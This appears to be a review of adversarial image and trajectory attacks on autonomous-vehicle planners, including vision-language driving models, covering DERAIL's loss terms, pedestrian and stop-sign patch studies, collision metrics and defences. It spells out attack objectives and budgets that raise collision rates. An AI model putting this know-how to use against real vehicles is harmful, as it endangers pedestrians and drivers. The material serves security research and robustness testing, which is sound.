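Without an attack, SimLingo completed every route, so the altered images clearly caused the failures. NCF only stopped the AV from moving, although it would look like the most dangerous attack if judged by route completion alone. Adversarial Flow Matching more often drove the AV off the road, while the cruder gradient attacks caused more collisions, partly because the AV drove further under them before failing. With only ten routes, a difference of ten percentage points in how often the AV got stuck is a single route.

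An altered image takes about 6.7 s to compute. A simulator can be paused during the computation, but an AV travelling at 10 m/s would cover 67 m in that time. Zeng and colleagues suggest inserting a few images at critical moments or applying the computed patterns to physical objects. The closed-loop experiment tested neither approach, because it used images computed for the current view throughout.

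### Little work on attention to pedestrians

Zeng and colleagues count collisions with vehicles, pedestrians and fixed objects together, so they report no separate result for pedestrians. Their loss covers whatever the planner attends to and whatever lies in the lower part of the image, rather than pedestrians specifically.

Few published attacks target a planner's attention to pedestrians. The closest is AdvEDM, described in a vulnerability database run by the AI security company Promptfoo. It alters an image so that a vision-language driving model no longer recognises a pedestrian at a crossing. It also preserves the model's attention to the traffic lights and lanes, so the model still describes the rest of the scene coherently and may decide to accelerate. The database entry illustrates the attack with an example but gives no collision rate.

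Other attacks use attention or involve pedestrians, but none targets a planner's attention to pedestrians. *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses attention to select the frames and camera views for optimising the attack. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians wear patches that can make a simulated AV stop. A direct test would lower the planner's attention to a crossing pedestrian and measure whether the planner still braked.

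### Turning a safe choice into an unsafe one

Many recent planners score a fixed set of candidate paths based on the camera images and follow the one with the highest score. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attack this choice with a method called DERAIL.

Suppose a planner chooses the higher-scoring of two candidate paths. Braking ends 10 m ahead and scores 2.0, while continuing ends 30 m ahead and scores 1.8, so the planner brakes. If an altered image lowers the braking score to 1.9 and raises the continuing score to 1.95, the planner continues instead, and its planned end point moves 20 m farther ahead. In a planner that produces a single path directly, the same image might have shifted the end point only slightly.

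Picking the highest score gives no useful gradient, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the choice the same. DERAIL therefore searches with a weighted average of all the candidates:

$$\hat{\tau} = \sum_v \text{softmax}(\beta \ell_v)\, \tau^{(v)}$$

Here $\tau^{(v)}$ is a candidate path, $\ell_v$ is its score, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the average favours high scores. With $\beta = 1$, the average end point in the example moves from 19.0 m to 20.3 m, so the search can detect progress before the planner's choice changes. The attacked planner still picks a single candidate.

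Bouzidi and colleagues also analyse how large a change is necessary. If a feature change of size $\lVert \Delta Z \rVert$ can move any score by at most $L \lVert \Delta Z \rVert$, it can close a gap of $m$ between two scores only if

$$2L \lVert \Delta Z \rVert > m$$

The inequality shows that a change of this size is necessary to flip the choice, not that it is sufficient, as they claim. A much larger change in an unhelpful direction could leave the choice the same. The evidence that these planners' choices are easy to flip therefore comes from the experiments.

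### The three parts of DERAIL's loss

DERAIL maximises a weighted sum of three terms. With $x_t$ the distance ahead and $y_t$ the distance to the side at step $t$ of the planned path, the first two are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aggr}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t x_t - \gamma \sum_t |y_t|, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{bound}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t |y_t| + \mu \max_t |y_t|$$

The first rewards driving far and straight ahead, and the second rewards moving to the side. The third rewards slow, jerky driving:

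$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{brake}} = -\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_t \Delta_t + \lambda \sum_t (\Delta_t - \Delta_{t-1})^2$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the distance between consecutive positions. The constants $\gamma$, $\mu$ and $\lambda$ set the balance within each term.

None of the terms in DERAIL's objective contains the position of another road user. The attack is designed to cause driving that tends to lead to collisions, such as failing to slow down, and the car collides if someone is in the way. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know where pedestrians and other cars are, but also can't target a particular one.

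The terms also work against each other, since the first rewards going fast and straight while the other two reward slowing down and swerving. Bouzidi and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured the collision rate:

| Loss | DiffusionDrive | GTRS-DP | GTRS-Aug | GTRS-Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.5% | 5.1% | 11.4% | 6.3% |
| All three terms | 63.3% | 66.5% | 60.8% | 48.7% |
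| Without the forward term | 40.5% | 53.2% | 44.3% | 17.7% |
| Without the sideways term | 46.8% | 59.5% | 58.9% | 43.0% |
| Without the braking term | 63.9% | 70.9% | 55.7% | 57.0% |

The forward term causes the most collisions. Dropping the braking term makes the attack more dangerous for three of the four planners, so an attacker who wanted only to cause collisions would probably leave it out.

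### Collisions and near misses

DiffusionDrive refines 20 candidate paths in two steps and then scores them. The three GTRS planners choose from 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 paths. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense also have separate learned scores for collision risk and other aspects of safety, but those scores depend on the same altered images. None of the four planners runs a separate geometric test on the chosen path, so a collision-risk monitor could help at that stage.

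In the main test, the attacker has full access to the planner and alters only the front camera's image. The attacker can change each pixel's colour values by at most 8 out of 255 levels, about 3% of the range. Searching for the best changes takes 20 steps of projected gradient descent, or one to two seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

The scenes come from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives in which other road users don't react to the AV. The collisions are therefore predicted ones, and NAVSIM counts only those for which the AV would be at fault. Each cell gives the share of scenes with a collision, followed by the share in which the time to collision fell below a safe threshold:

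| Attack | DiffusionDrive | GTRS-DP | GTRS-Aug | GTRS-Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% / 4.3% | 11.3% / 12.1% | 9.5% / 10.0% | 7.9% / 8.2% |
| Change the image features | 1.0% / 4.0% | 16.0% / 17.7% | 11.2% / 13.5% | 5.7% / 7.0% |
| Maximise the planner's training error | 9.1% / 21.5% | 29.8% / 33.2% | 30.7% / 32.6% | 8.0% / 8.8% |
| DERAIL | 38.4% / 52.7% | 50.7% / 58.2% | 45.0% / 51.4% | 25.8% / 27.5% |

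DERAIL caused the most collisions on every planner. Bouzidi and colleagues also report a 100% success rate, but this measure must be very lenient, because in a separate test on one recorded drive, a random pattern also scored 100% against GTRS-Aug without changing its collision rate.

More search steps make the attack much stronger. On GTRS-Aug, the collision rate rose from 31.65% with 5 steps to 44.3% with 10, 50.6% with 20 and 60.76% with 50. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 79 scenes, with collisions rising from 25 to 48. Bouzidi and colleagues consider 20 steps a practical limit because the gains diminish. But going from 20 to 50 steps added about ten percentage points, so the main results probably understate what an attacker could do with more steps.

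An attack with 20 steps that changed the image by at most 2 levels out of 255 still caused collisions in 30.4% of the scenes. Increasing the limit from 8 levels to 32 added less than four percentage points to the collision rate.

A second version of the attack digitally pastes the same fixed pattern onto nearby vehicles in every scene. It raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6%, but GTRS-DP's only from 9.3% to 10.7%. These results are hard to compare with those of the main test because the collision rates without an attack differ. Without an attack, GTRS-Dense collided in 7.9% of scenes in the main test and 0.7% in this one.

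### Why a larger path error may not mean more collisions

Older attacks on end-to-end planners mostly tried to make the output as wrong as possible. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung et al., 2026; first appeared in 2024) searches for a single image change that would disrupt both steering and speed throughout a driving video. It adjusts the weights of these two goals during the search so that neither dominates, but the weights don't account for image regions or possible collisions. The average steering error was 29.2° and 25.6° on two planners but 3.5° on a third, which contained a Transformer. All the tests were open-loop.

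*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) also reports path error. Images computed to mislead a mapping model moved the path planned by VAD, an end-to-end planner, by 0.54 m on average, compared with 0.46 m for projected gradient descent. A shift of half a metre could make an AV hit a cyclist or have no effect on safety, depending on its direction.

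In the DERAIL tests, the attack that maximised training error comes closest to this approach. That error includes distance from the recorded path and errors in detecting road users and mapping the scene. On GTRS-Dense, the attack lowered the overall driving score by 17% and increased the share of scenes where the AV left the road from 1.0% to 10.7%, but the collision rate hardly changed, rising from 7.9% to 8.0%. DERAIL raised the collision rate to 25.8% with the same limit on image changes and the same number of steps.

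Bouzidi and colleagues used gradients to look for the cause, measuring how well each attack's search direction matched one computed specifically to cause collisions. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. On two recorded drives, DERAIL averaged 0.35 and 0.50. An attack that maximised the error in the denoising step, which some planners use to refine their paths, averaged −0.02 and −0.07. This is good evidence that the goal of the search matters as much as its strength.

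The weak results for changing image features are also relevant to Adversarial Flow Matching, which works in a similar way. Adversarial Flow Matching misled TransFuser and SimLingo, so changing features can be enough to mislead some planners. But the feature attack caused no additional collisions against DiffusionDrive, and it is unknown whether attention weighting would have helped.

### Collisions with pedestrians when nobody interferes

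Collision rates under attack mean little without knowing how often the planners fail anyway. Ramesh, Azer and Flohr (2025), in *HABIT*, placed pedestrians with realistic movements in the CARLA driving simulator. They selected 4,730 movements from motion-capture recordings, including hesitation at the kerb and sudden crossings, and tested three end-to-end planners on 110 routes:

| Planner | Collisions per km | Risk of serious injury | Needless braking | Pedestrian forecast error (ADE) |
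|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 5.24 | 11.0% | 33% | 1.64 m |
| TransFuser | 7.43 | 12.9% | 12% | 1.87 m |
| BEVDriver | 7.19 | 12.4% | – | – |

The same planners have few or no collisions on CARLA's standard test, where pedestrians follow simple scripts. Here TransFuser had a collision about every 135 m. This rate is not an estimate for real streets, because the pedestrians often start to cross when the AV approaches and don't try to avoid it. A human driver on the same routes would be a useful comparison.

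The injury risk depends on the impact speed $v$ in metres per second:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(3.164 - 0.288v)}$$

TransFuser's 12.9% risk corresponds to an impact at about 4.4 m/s (16 km/h), while an impact at 10 m/s would carry a risk of 43%. The formula gives a risk of 4% even at zero speed, so it overstates the risk of very gentle contact.

Two further tests of InterFuser point to a problem with forecasting. When every pedestrian stood still, it had only 0.16 collisions per kilometre, so most of the collisions in the full test must involve moving pedestrians. In one case, it waited 12 s for someone who did not intend to cross. When every pedestrian crossed from the left, it had 8.35 collisions per kilometre. It had evidently detected these pedestrians, but it often predicted that they were walking to the left when they were walking to the right. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this error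 to unbalanced training data.

The needless-braking figures give the share of braking events in which nobody was crossing. This share was 64% when all the pedestrians stood still and 9% when all of them crossed. It would fall as more pedestrians crossed even if the planner braked at random, so the figures need careful interpretation.

### Rendered pedestrians in recorded streets

Simulated graphics could explain some of those failures. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation*, instead inserted realistic pedestrians into 88 reconstructed nuScenes scenes. They trained the path generator on ordinary pedestrian movement and then on conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians from real traffic videos. These are the averages for seven planners, on a scale from 0 to 100:

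| Measure | Original scenes | With dangerous pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score (HDScore) | 88.8 | 47.4 |
| Route completion | 96.9 | 60.3 |
| Avoiding collisions | 96.9 | 84.0 |
| Safe time to collision | 91.6 | 82.1 |
| Staying on the road | 98.1 | 98.0 |

The fall in the overall score from 88.8 to 47.4 looks worse than the collision measure because this open-loop test stops a route as soon as the planned path leads to a collision within half a second. The route then gets no credit for the part that remains, which probably accounts for most of the drop.

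A planner that would have slowed down earlier also gets no benefit from this in an open-loop test. This may be why six of the seven planners scored almost the same, between 47.7 and 51.9. But the test does show that these planners often fail to plan around a pedestrian at short notice, even though they keep to the road.

### Detecting the danger and still hitting it

Neither pedestrian study separates collisions in which the planner missed the person from those in which it detected them. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, did this for other vehicles. They ran DiffusionDrive in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test with rendered images of real streets, and counted a vehicle as detected if the planner had found it at least half the time while it was 5 to 35 m away:

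| Other vehicle | Detected, collision | Detected, no collision | Missed, collision | Missed, no collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 6.8% | 82.9% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Oncoming | 52.5% | 41.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| From the side | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| All episodes | 27.8% | 65.3% | 1.2% | 5.7% |

DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collision episodes, and SparseDrive, another planner, in 95.8%. Changing the detection threshold moved DiffusionDrive's figure between 89% and 98%, so the result doesn't depend much on the threshold.

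The planner detected the vehicle in 93% of all episodes, so the 95.9% detection rate in collision episodes is only slightly higher than usual. Still, detecting every missed vehicle could have prevented at most about 4% of the collision episodes.

Retraining provides stronger evidence that the information needed to avoid many of these collisions was already reaching the planning stage. Seyam and colleagues left the perception part of each planner unchanged and retrained the planning part on ordinary driving and 50 generated scenes with a dangerous vehicle and a safe escape route. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 37.5% to 19.2%, and SparseDrive's fell from 28.0% to 12.2%.

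The analysis doesn't distinguish between kinds of "planning" error. A planner that detects a car may still forecast its path wrongly, give it too little attention, or respond badly to a correct forecast.

Extending this result to pedestrians is an inference, since the generated scenes contained none. Pedestrians are smaller than cars and more easily hidden, so detection failures may be more common. But InterFuser's mistakes about which way people were walking are the same kind of failure, in which the planner detects the danger but misjudges what it will do. If this is typical, pedestrian avoidance often fails after the planner detects a person and before it chooses a path. An attacker would then not need to prevent detection, and a test that checked only detections could miss the attack.

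## Which measures show a loss of safety

Several steps lie between an altered input and a crash, and each measure in this literature covers only one or two of them. The table compares the eight measures that matter most for the attacks above. "Reference" means the standard of comparison.

| Measure | What it gives | Reference | Stage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement error (ADE, FDE) | Distance between forecast and true positions | Recorded future | Forecast | Direction, and where the AV is |
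| Directional deviation | Average error towards a chosen side | Recorded future | Forecast | Timing, and where the AV is going |
| Planning-aware error | Displacement error weighted by its influence on the AV's plan | Recorded future and a model of planning costs | Forecast | The AV's actual response and, in one version, missed conflicts |
| Predicted collision rate | Share of forecasts or scenes with a contact | Another forecast, or the AV's planned or recorded path | Forecast or plan | Whether the AV would react, and the speed of impact |
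| Time to collision | Seconds until contact if nobody changes speed or direction | Current positions and speeds | Plan or simulation | Severity, and room to swerve |
| Required braking | Deceleration needed to avoid contact | AV's speed and distance to the obstacle | Plan | Reaction time, and whether the obstacle is real |
| Simulated collisions | Impacts per run, scene or kilometre | The same drive without an attack | Simulation | Near misses, and anything the simulator leaves out |
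| Unnecessary braking | Stops or hard braking without a real conflict | The same drive without an attack | Plan or simulation | Missed dangers, and traffic close behind |

### Two forecasts with the same error

Suppose an AV drives straight ahead at 15 m/s. In the lane to its right, 3.5 m away, another car travels at 10 m/s, with its centre 10 m ahead of the AV's. Both cars are 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, and the other car will stay in its lane. One altered history makes the forecast drift to the right at 1 m/s, away from the AV. Another makes it drift to the left at the same speed, into the AV's lane. With a forecast position every half second for 3 s, the errors in both cases are 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 m:

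| Measure | Forecast veers away | Forecast veers into the AV's lane |
|---|---|---|
| ADE | 1.75 m | 1.75 m |
| FDE | 3.0 m | 3.0 m |
| Deviation towards the AV | −1.75 m | 1.75 m |
| Predicted collision | No | Yes, after 2 s |
| Braking needed to stay behind | None | 2.3 m/s² |

The braking figure of 2.3 m/s² is 5² / (2 × 5.5), because the AV must lose its 5 m/s of excess speed within the 5.5 m between the two bumpers.

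Directional deviation distinguishes the two forecasts here only because the other car is not about to cut in. If it were, the dangerous error would be to predict that it stays in its lane, and that error would point away from the AV.

An attack that causes a larger displacement error can produce fewer predicted collisions. In the left-turn tests by Schumann and colleagues, the attack that moved positions freely caused the largest error, raising ADE from 0.12 m to 4.05 m, but the share of forecast paths that hit the AV fell from 1.5% to 0.7%, the lowest of any attack. The attack with a constrained past and future raised ADE only to 0.25 m, and 2.1% of the forecast paths hit the AV. Schumann and colleagues suggest that large errors often produce a turn wide enough to miss the oncoming AV. All these collision shares are small, so none of the attacks was good at creating false conflicts.

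### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

Planning-aware error tries to keep the simplicity of ADE while giving more weight to the forecasts that matter to the AV. The obvious way to find out which ones matter is to run a planner on each forecast, but the result would then depend on the planner. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, instead estimate a planning cost from recorded driving. The cost is a weighted sum of terms such as distance from the goal, control effort and closeness to other road users. Its gradient with respect to a forecast position shows how much a small shift in that forecast would change the cost of the AV's plan. The size of this gradient, $g_a$ for road user $a$, is the planning sensitivity. The weighted error for $N$ road users is

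$$E_{\text{plan}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a=1}^{N} f_a E_a, \qquad f_a = 1 + \frac{g_a}{\sum_b g_b}$$

where $E_a$ is the ordinary error, such as ADE. Suppose the AV is following one car, with a sensitivity of 0.9, while another car with a sensitivity of 0.1 drives away on a side street. If the forecast is wrong by 3 m for the first car and 1 m for the second, the weighted error is (1.9 × 3 + 1.1 × 1) / 2 = 3.4 m. If the errors are the other way round, it is 2.6 m. The ordinary average is 2 m in both cases.

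Ivanovic and Pavone also compare two forecasts of a single vehicle coming towards the AV, both with an ADE of 0.075. The sensitivity is 0.90 for the forecast that veers into the AV's path, 0.21 for the one that steers away, and 0.57 for the true future. Here they use a different weight:

$$f = 1 + \max(0,\; g_{\text{forecast}} - g_{\text{true}})$$

This gives 1.33 for the first forecast and 1 for the second. The paper describes the first forecast's weighted error as 25% higher, but by this formula it is 33% higher. The second forecast's error is 25% lower than the first's, which is probably where the 25% figure comes from.

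This second formula has a serious flaw, because it gives no additional weight to errors that miss a conflict. In such cases, the real car enters the AV's path while the forecast car passes safely, so the true sensitivity is high, the forecast's is low, and the difference is negative. The formula therefore penalises false alarms more heavily than missed conflicts, which Schumann and colleagues consider far worse. Using the absolute value of the difference would fix this.

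Even an imperfect weighting can change which forecaster looks safer. Under the main attack in *AdvDO*, FDE was 8.56 m for Trajectron++ with a map and 6.01 m for AgentFormer without one. The planning-aware FDE reversed the order, at 3.85 for Trajectron++ and 5.91 for AgentFormer. Many of Trajectron++'s errors were evidently in positions that mattered little to the AV. The weights in the formulas above are never less than 1, yet most planning-aware errors in *AdvDO* are smaller than the ordinary ones. *AdvDO* must therefore have used other weights or averaged over different road users, so its planning-aware figures are comparable only with one another.

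### What "collision rate" refers to

Papers use "collision rate" for very different events. Saadatnejad and colleagues count a collision when the forecasts put two pedestrians within 0.2 m of each other, with no vehicle involved. Lou and colleagues count one when a parked car, moved along its forecast path, would touch the AV on its original plan. In the planner tests of *AdvDO*, a collision means that the simulated AV hits another vehicle. The highest rates in these three studies are 90%, 63% and 17%, respectively, so ranking the attacks by collision rate would put the pedestrian attack first, although its measure is the furthest from an actual crash.

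The denominators differ too. The pedestrian rate includes a collision with any neighbour, so it is higher in crowded scenes. If each neighbour had an independent 2% chance of a predicted collision, the rate would be 2% with one neighbour and about 18% with ten.

Schumann and colleagues use two collision rates in the same paper. One is the share of sampled forecasts that hit the AV:

$$CR_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_t\, c(\hat{y}^{k,t}, e^t)$$

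Here $\hat{y}^{k,t}$ is the target agent's position in the $k$-th of $K$ forecasts, $e^t$ is the AV's recorded position, and $c$ is 1 if the outlines of the two vehicles overlap and 0 otherwise. The other rate uses the target agent's altered future path instead of the forecasts, so it measures how often the attacker's car would collide with the AV if the AV kept to its recorded path. In the false-negative attack, the first rate was about 2% and the second 72%. The danger is that the altered path would often cause a collision that few of the forecasts show.

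Averaging $CR_{\text{pred}}$ over scenes loses further information. With 100 forecasts per scene, an average of 2% could mean that two forecasts predict a collision in every scene, or that all 100 do so in 2% of scenes. A cautious planner might brake in every scene in the first case but only rarely in the second.

Collision rates can therefore rank attacks only when the event, the denominator, the scenes and the AV are the same.

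### Time to collision and required braking

A collision count treats a near miss as a success. Time to collision is more sensitive. If the gap to an obstacle is $d$ and the AV closes it at speed $v$, then

$$TTC = \frac{d}{v}, \qquad a = \frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{v}{2\,TTC}$$

where $a$ is the constant braking that would just avoid contact. For a stationary obstacle, $v$ is the AV's own speed.

Suppose a false forecast or detection box puts a stationary obstacle in front of an AV travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). If the obstacle appears 25 m ahead, the AV needs 4.5 m/s² to stop in time. If it appears 12 m ahead, the AV needs about 9.4 m/s². The last column assumes that the AV takes half a second to begin braking:

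| AV speed | Distance to obstacle | Time to collision | Required braking | Required braking after 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 25 m | 1.7 s | 4.5 m/s² | 6.4 m/s² |
| 15 m/s | 12 m | 0.8 s | 9.4 m/s² | 25 m/s² |
| 5 m/s | 4 m | 0.8 s | 3.1 m/s² | 8.3 m/s² |

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses 3.4 m/s² as a safe deceleration and 6.0 m/s² as the maximum. By that standard, the AV can brake hard enough for the obstacle at 25 m, though uncomfortably, but not for the one at 12 m. The last two rows have the same time to collision, but the faster AV has to brake three times as hard, so a test that reports time to collision should also report the speed.

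When an AV brakes for a false obstacle, the danger is that a car behind will hit it. Harder braking makes this more likely, but a count of needless braking events would treat hard and moderate braking alike. Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, and the following driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², stopping in 33.75 m. If the AV brakes at 4.5 m/s², it stops in 25 m, so the follower needs a gap of at least 8.75 m. If the AV brakes at 9.4 m/s², it stops in 12 m, and the follower needs almost 22 m. A driver following one second behind, at 15 m, would stop in time in the first case and hit the AV in the second.

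Neither formula includes impact severity. Saadatnejad and colleagues suggest extending their attack to account for the speed at which people collide, and they call for more study of time to collision as an alternative to ADE.

### Scores that combine several measures

Benchmarks for end-to-end planners often merge such measures into a single number. The NAVSIM score, as Wang and colleagues give it in their 2026 comparison of planners, is

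$$\text{Score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

where NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. Each value lies between 0 and 1. If a planner is otherwise perfect, losing 24% of its progress lowers the average score by 10%, exactly as much as crashing in one scene out of ten. An attack that slows the AV down and one that makes it crash can therefore look equally harmful.

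Across eight planners, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving performance. The correlations were lower for its individual parts, at 0.83 for progress, 0.59 for time to collision and 0.45 for avoiding collisions. These figures don't show that collision measures are poor guides to safety, because all eight planners avoided collisions in 97.8 to 99.5% of scenes, which leaves little difference to rank. The result also depends heavily on one planner, SafeDrive. Without it, the correlations rise to about 0.79 for time to collision and 0.67 for avoiding collisions.

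The closed-loop score, too, measures more than safety. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.50, and in one version each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.70. Two slow-driving penalties then lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does.

*iPad* (2025) compared 20 training checkpoints from each of two versions of one planner. Checkpoints with better open-loop scores for collisions and time to collision tended to drive worse in closed-loop tests. The paper suggests this happens because recorded road users don't react to the AV. None of the planners was under attack, and an attack that raises the collision rate from 1% to 38% is far easier to measure than the differences between good planners. Even so, open-loop collision counts clearly can't replace a closed-loop test.

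### When a fooled component doesn't change the driving

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested how far errors in stop-sign detection carry through a driving system by combining published attacks on detectors with the rest of the system. They filmed altered signs from up to 45 m away and recorded how often each detector missed them at each distance. In a simulator, they removed detections at the same rates while a tracker, a planner and a controller drove the car. The detectors date from before 2021, so the rates are of historical interest.

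The most effective attack made the detector, YOLOv2, miss the stop sign 71% of the time, averaged over nine distance ranges. But the car never ran the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph in this or any of the other attacks. Most of the misses were at long range, where YOLOv2 couldn't detect an unaltered sign either. An unaltered sign would have had a miss rate of 66% by the same calculation. As the car came closer, the detector found the sign in time for the tracker to register it before the car had to brake.

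Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances where a missed detection still affects braking. For pedestrians wearing patterned shirts, they compared an existing attack with the redesigned one, using three detectors and three speeds. On average, the car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs with the existing attack and 82% with the redesigned one. The results for YOLOv5 show how little the usual measure reveals:

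| YOLOv5 | Existing attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detections, average over all distances | 53% | 56% |
| Missed detections at 10–15 m | 17% | 62% |
| Missed detections at 15–20 m | 37% | 75% |
| Runs with a pedestrian collision | 23% | 80% |

The averages over all distances are nearly the same, but the collision rate more than triples. Each combination of detector and speed had only ten runs, so the individual rates are rough, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The simulator removed detections at random, whereas real misses probably occur in consecutive frames, because one frame looks much like the next. Consecutive misses make a tracker more likely to drop an object, so the test may understate what the older attacks could do.

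The outcome also depends on how hard the car can brake. With Baidu Apollo's tracking settings, one of the older stop-sign attacks made a car travelling at 35 mph run the sign in 20% of trials when it braked at 3.4 m/s², but in none when it could brake at 6.0 m/s².

*Dynamic Deception*, a simulator study from February 2026, found a similar gap with SimLingo. Pedestrians wore a pattern designed to look like a stop sign to the AV. A single pedestrian never made the car stop in ten runs, whether standing or walking. Two standing together also failed to stop it, but two walking alongside the car stopped it in five runs out of ten. More false detections did not mean more stops, since SimLingo reported a stop sign 25.8 times per run for the standing pair and 22.3 times for the moving pair. *Dynamic Deception* suggests that the moving pair stayed in view for longer and slowed the car before it reached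 the junction.

The pattern itself may have contributed less than the headline result suggests. Two moving pedestrians in plain shirts stopped the car once in ten runs, and two in shirts with an ordinary picture of a flower stopped it three times. The difference between those three stops and the pattern's five could easily be chance. SimLingo was the only one of 27 driving agents that obeyed stop signs as expected, so the others might not have reacted at all.

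Both studies attack detection, so applying their findings to forecasts is an inference. But forecasts have the same problem, and *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* adds two reasons for it. The AV's response to a forecast changes how nearby drivers behave, which a fixed recording can't show. Computation time also matters, because a more accurate but slower forecaster may lead to worse driving.

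### What a sound test would report

A sound test would first report the largest change the attack makes to the input, and the acceleration and curvature a car would need to produce it. Schumann and colleagues argue that error and collision rates are insufficient without this information. The test would then report ADE, FDE and the deviation towards the AV's path, measured against a future that the target agent could still reach. For predicted collisions, it would define contact, give both the share of forecasts and the share of scenes, and separate missed conflicts from false ones.

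The main results would come from a closed-loop test in which other road users react. They would include collisions and impact speeds, the shortest time to collision, the hardest braking, and how often the AV braked without a real conflict. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports collision rates and displacement errors separately at every half second up to 6 s, rather than as a combined score. This shows when a small error starts to grow, and the same format would suit the results of attack tests.

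Every result also needs two comparisons from the same scenes, one with no attack and one with a harmless change of similar size, such as random noise or the flower picture. The number of runs matters as much. Ten runs can't establish that an AV is safe from an attack, because an attack that fails all ten times could still have a true success rate of about 25%.

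## Defences and what they guarantee

Developers can train a forecaster to withstand altered histories, or the AV can reject suspicious ones before forecasting. The AV can also average its forecasts over many noisy copies of the history, which is the only one of these approaches that has a proven guarantee. A separate monitor can brake if the resulting plan still looks likely to end in a collision.

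### Training on attacked histories

Adversarial training exposes the forecaster to attacks while it is learning. At each training step, a search alters the history to make the forecast as wrong as possible, and the forecaster then adjusts its parameters θ to reduce the error:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}_\theta(X + \delta, Y)$$

Here ε is the perturbation limit for each coordinate.

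The constant-velocity forecaster shows why this tends to reduce accuracy. If it counted only half of a car's apparent sideways speed, the attack with a 0.2 m limit would move its forecast by 1.4 m after 3 s instead of 2.6 m. But if a car really were drifting sideways at 1 m/s, the forecast would be 1.5 m short after 3 s.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, found that standard adversarial training works poorly on forecasters that use random numbers to produce several futures. The randomness obscures the gradient, so the forecaster trains against weak attacks. Their method, RobustTraj, fixes the random numbers at their most likely values while searching for attacks. On a small version of AgentFormer, this change alone achieved 94% of the full method's reduction in error under attacks limited to 0.5 m, but it also raised the error on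 normal histories from 2.05 m to 2.61 m.

To recover that accuracy, Cao and colleagues trained on unaltered histories alongside the attacked ones, added drivable paths from a vehicle model, and penalised large changes in the forecaster's internal summary of the history. These additions brought the error on unaltered histories back down to 2.14 m.

Adversarial training can lead a generative model to ignore its input. In one experiment, a model had to complete images of handwritten digits from their top-left quarters. After training on attacked quarters, it drew the same digit whichever quarter it was given. A trajectory predictor that ignored the observed history would also be robust to perturbations of that history, but its forecasts would be useless.

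These are the results for the full AgentFormer on nuScenes, with ADE measured on the best of five futures:

| Training | ADE, no attack | ADE, 0.5 m limit | ADE, 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 m | 5.09 m | 8.57 m |
| Augmentation and smoothing, from Zhang and colleagues | 2.13–2.17 m | 4.14 m | 6.62 m |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.52–2.56 m | 3.81 m | 6.81 m |
| RobustTraj | 1.91–1.95 m | 2.73 m | 2.86 m |

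At the 0.5 m limit, RobustTraj cut the error under attack by 46% and raised the error without an attack by only 3%. However, the attack in this test had no limits on acceleration. When Cao and colleagues used Zhang and colleagues' older search, which has physical limits, the undefended error was only 2.62 m, and RobustTraj reduced it by 18% to 2.14 m.

Doubling the limit raised RobustTraj's error by only 0.13 m, which is also surprising. The forecaster may have become robust, but training can also flatten the gradient around each history, which makes a gradient search fail without removing the harmful perturbations. A search that doesn't use gradients, such as DTP-Attack, would help distinguish these explanations.

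Cao and colleagues also connected AgentFormer to a planner that replans as it drives. Under attack, the ordinary version led to ten collisions, and RobustTraj avoided all ten. This is encouraging, but the result covers only cases in which the ordinary version crashed, so it would not include any new crashes that retraining caused.

### Detecting suspicious paths

A detector looks for histories that don't resemble normal driving, without changing the forecaster. Schumann and colleagues point to one by Fan, Wang and Li (2024), which is trained without labelled attacks and could help an AV avoid relying on an adversarial car's path.

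*Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories* (2023) develops two detectors, one trained with labelled attacks and one without. The first learns to represent normal and adversarial paths as differently as possible. The second learns to compress and rebuild paths, using information about driving behaviour, and treats a path it rebuilds badly as suspect. Context matters for both, because hard braking that is normal before a junction would be odd on an empty road.

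A detector on an AV would need an extremely low false-alarm rate. Suppose it catches 90% of adversarial paths and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. If one path in a million is adversarial, only about one alarm in 11,000 is real. An AV that checks 20 road users once a second would average one false alarm every five seconds. That rate might be tolerable if an alarm only triggers smoothing, but not if it makes the AV brake.

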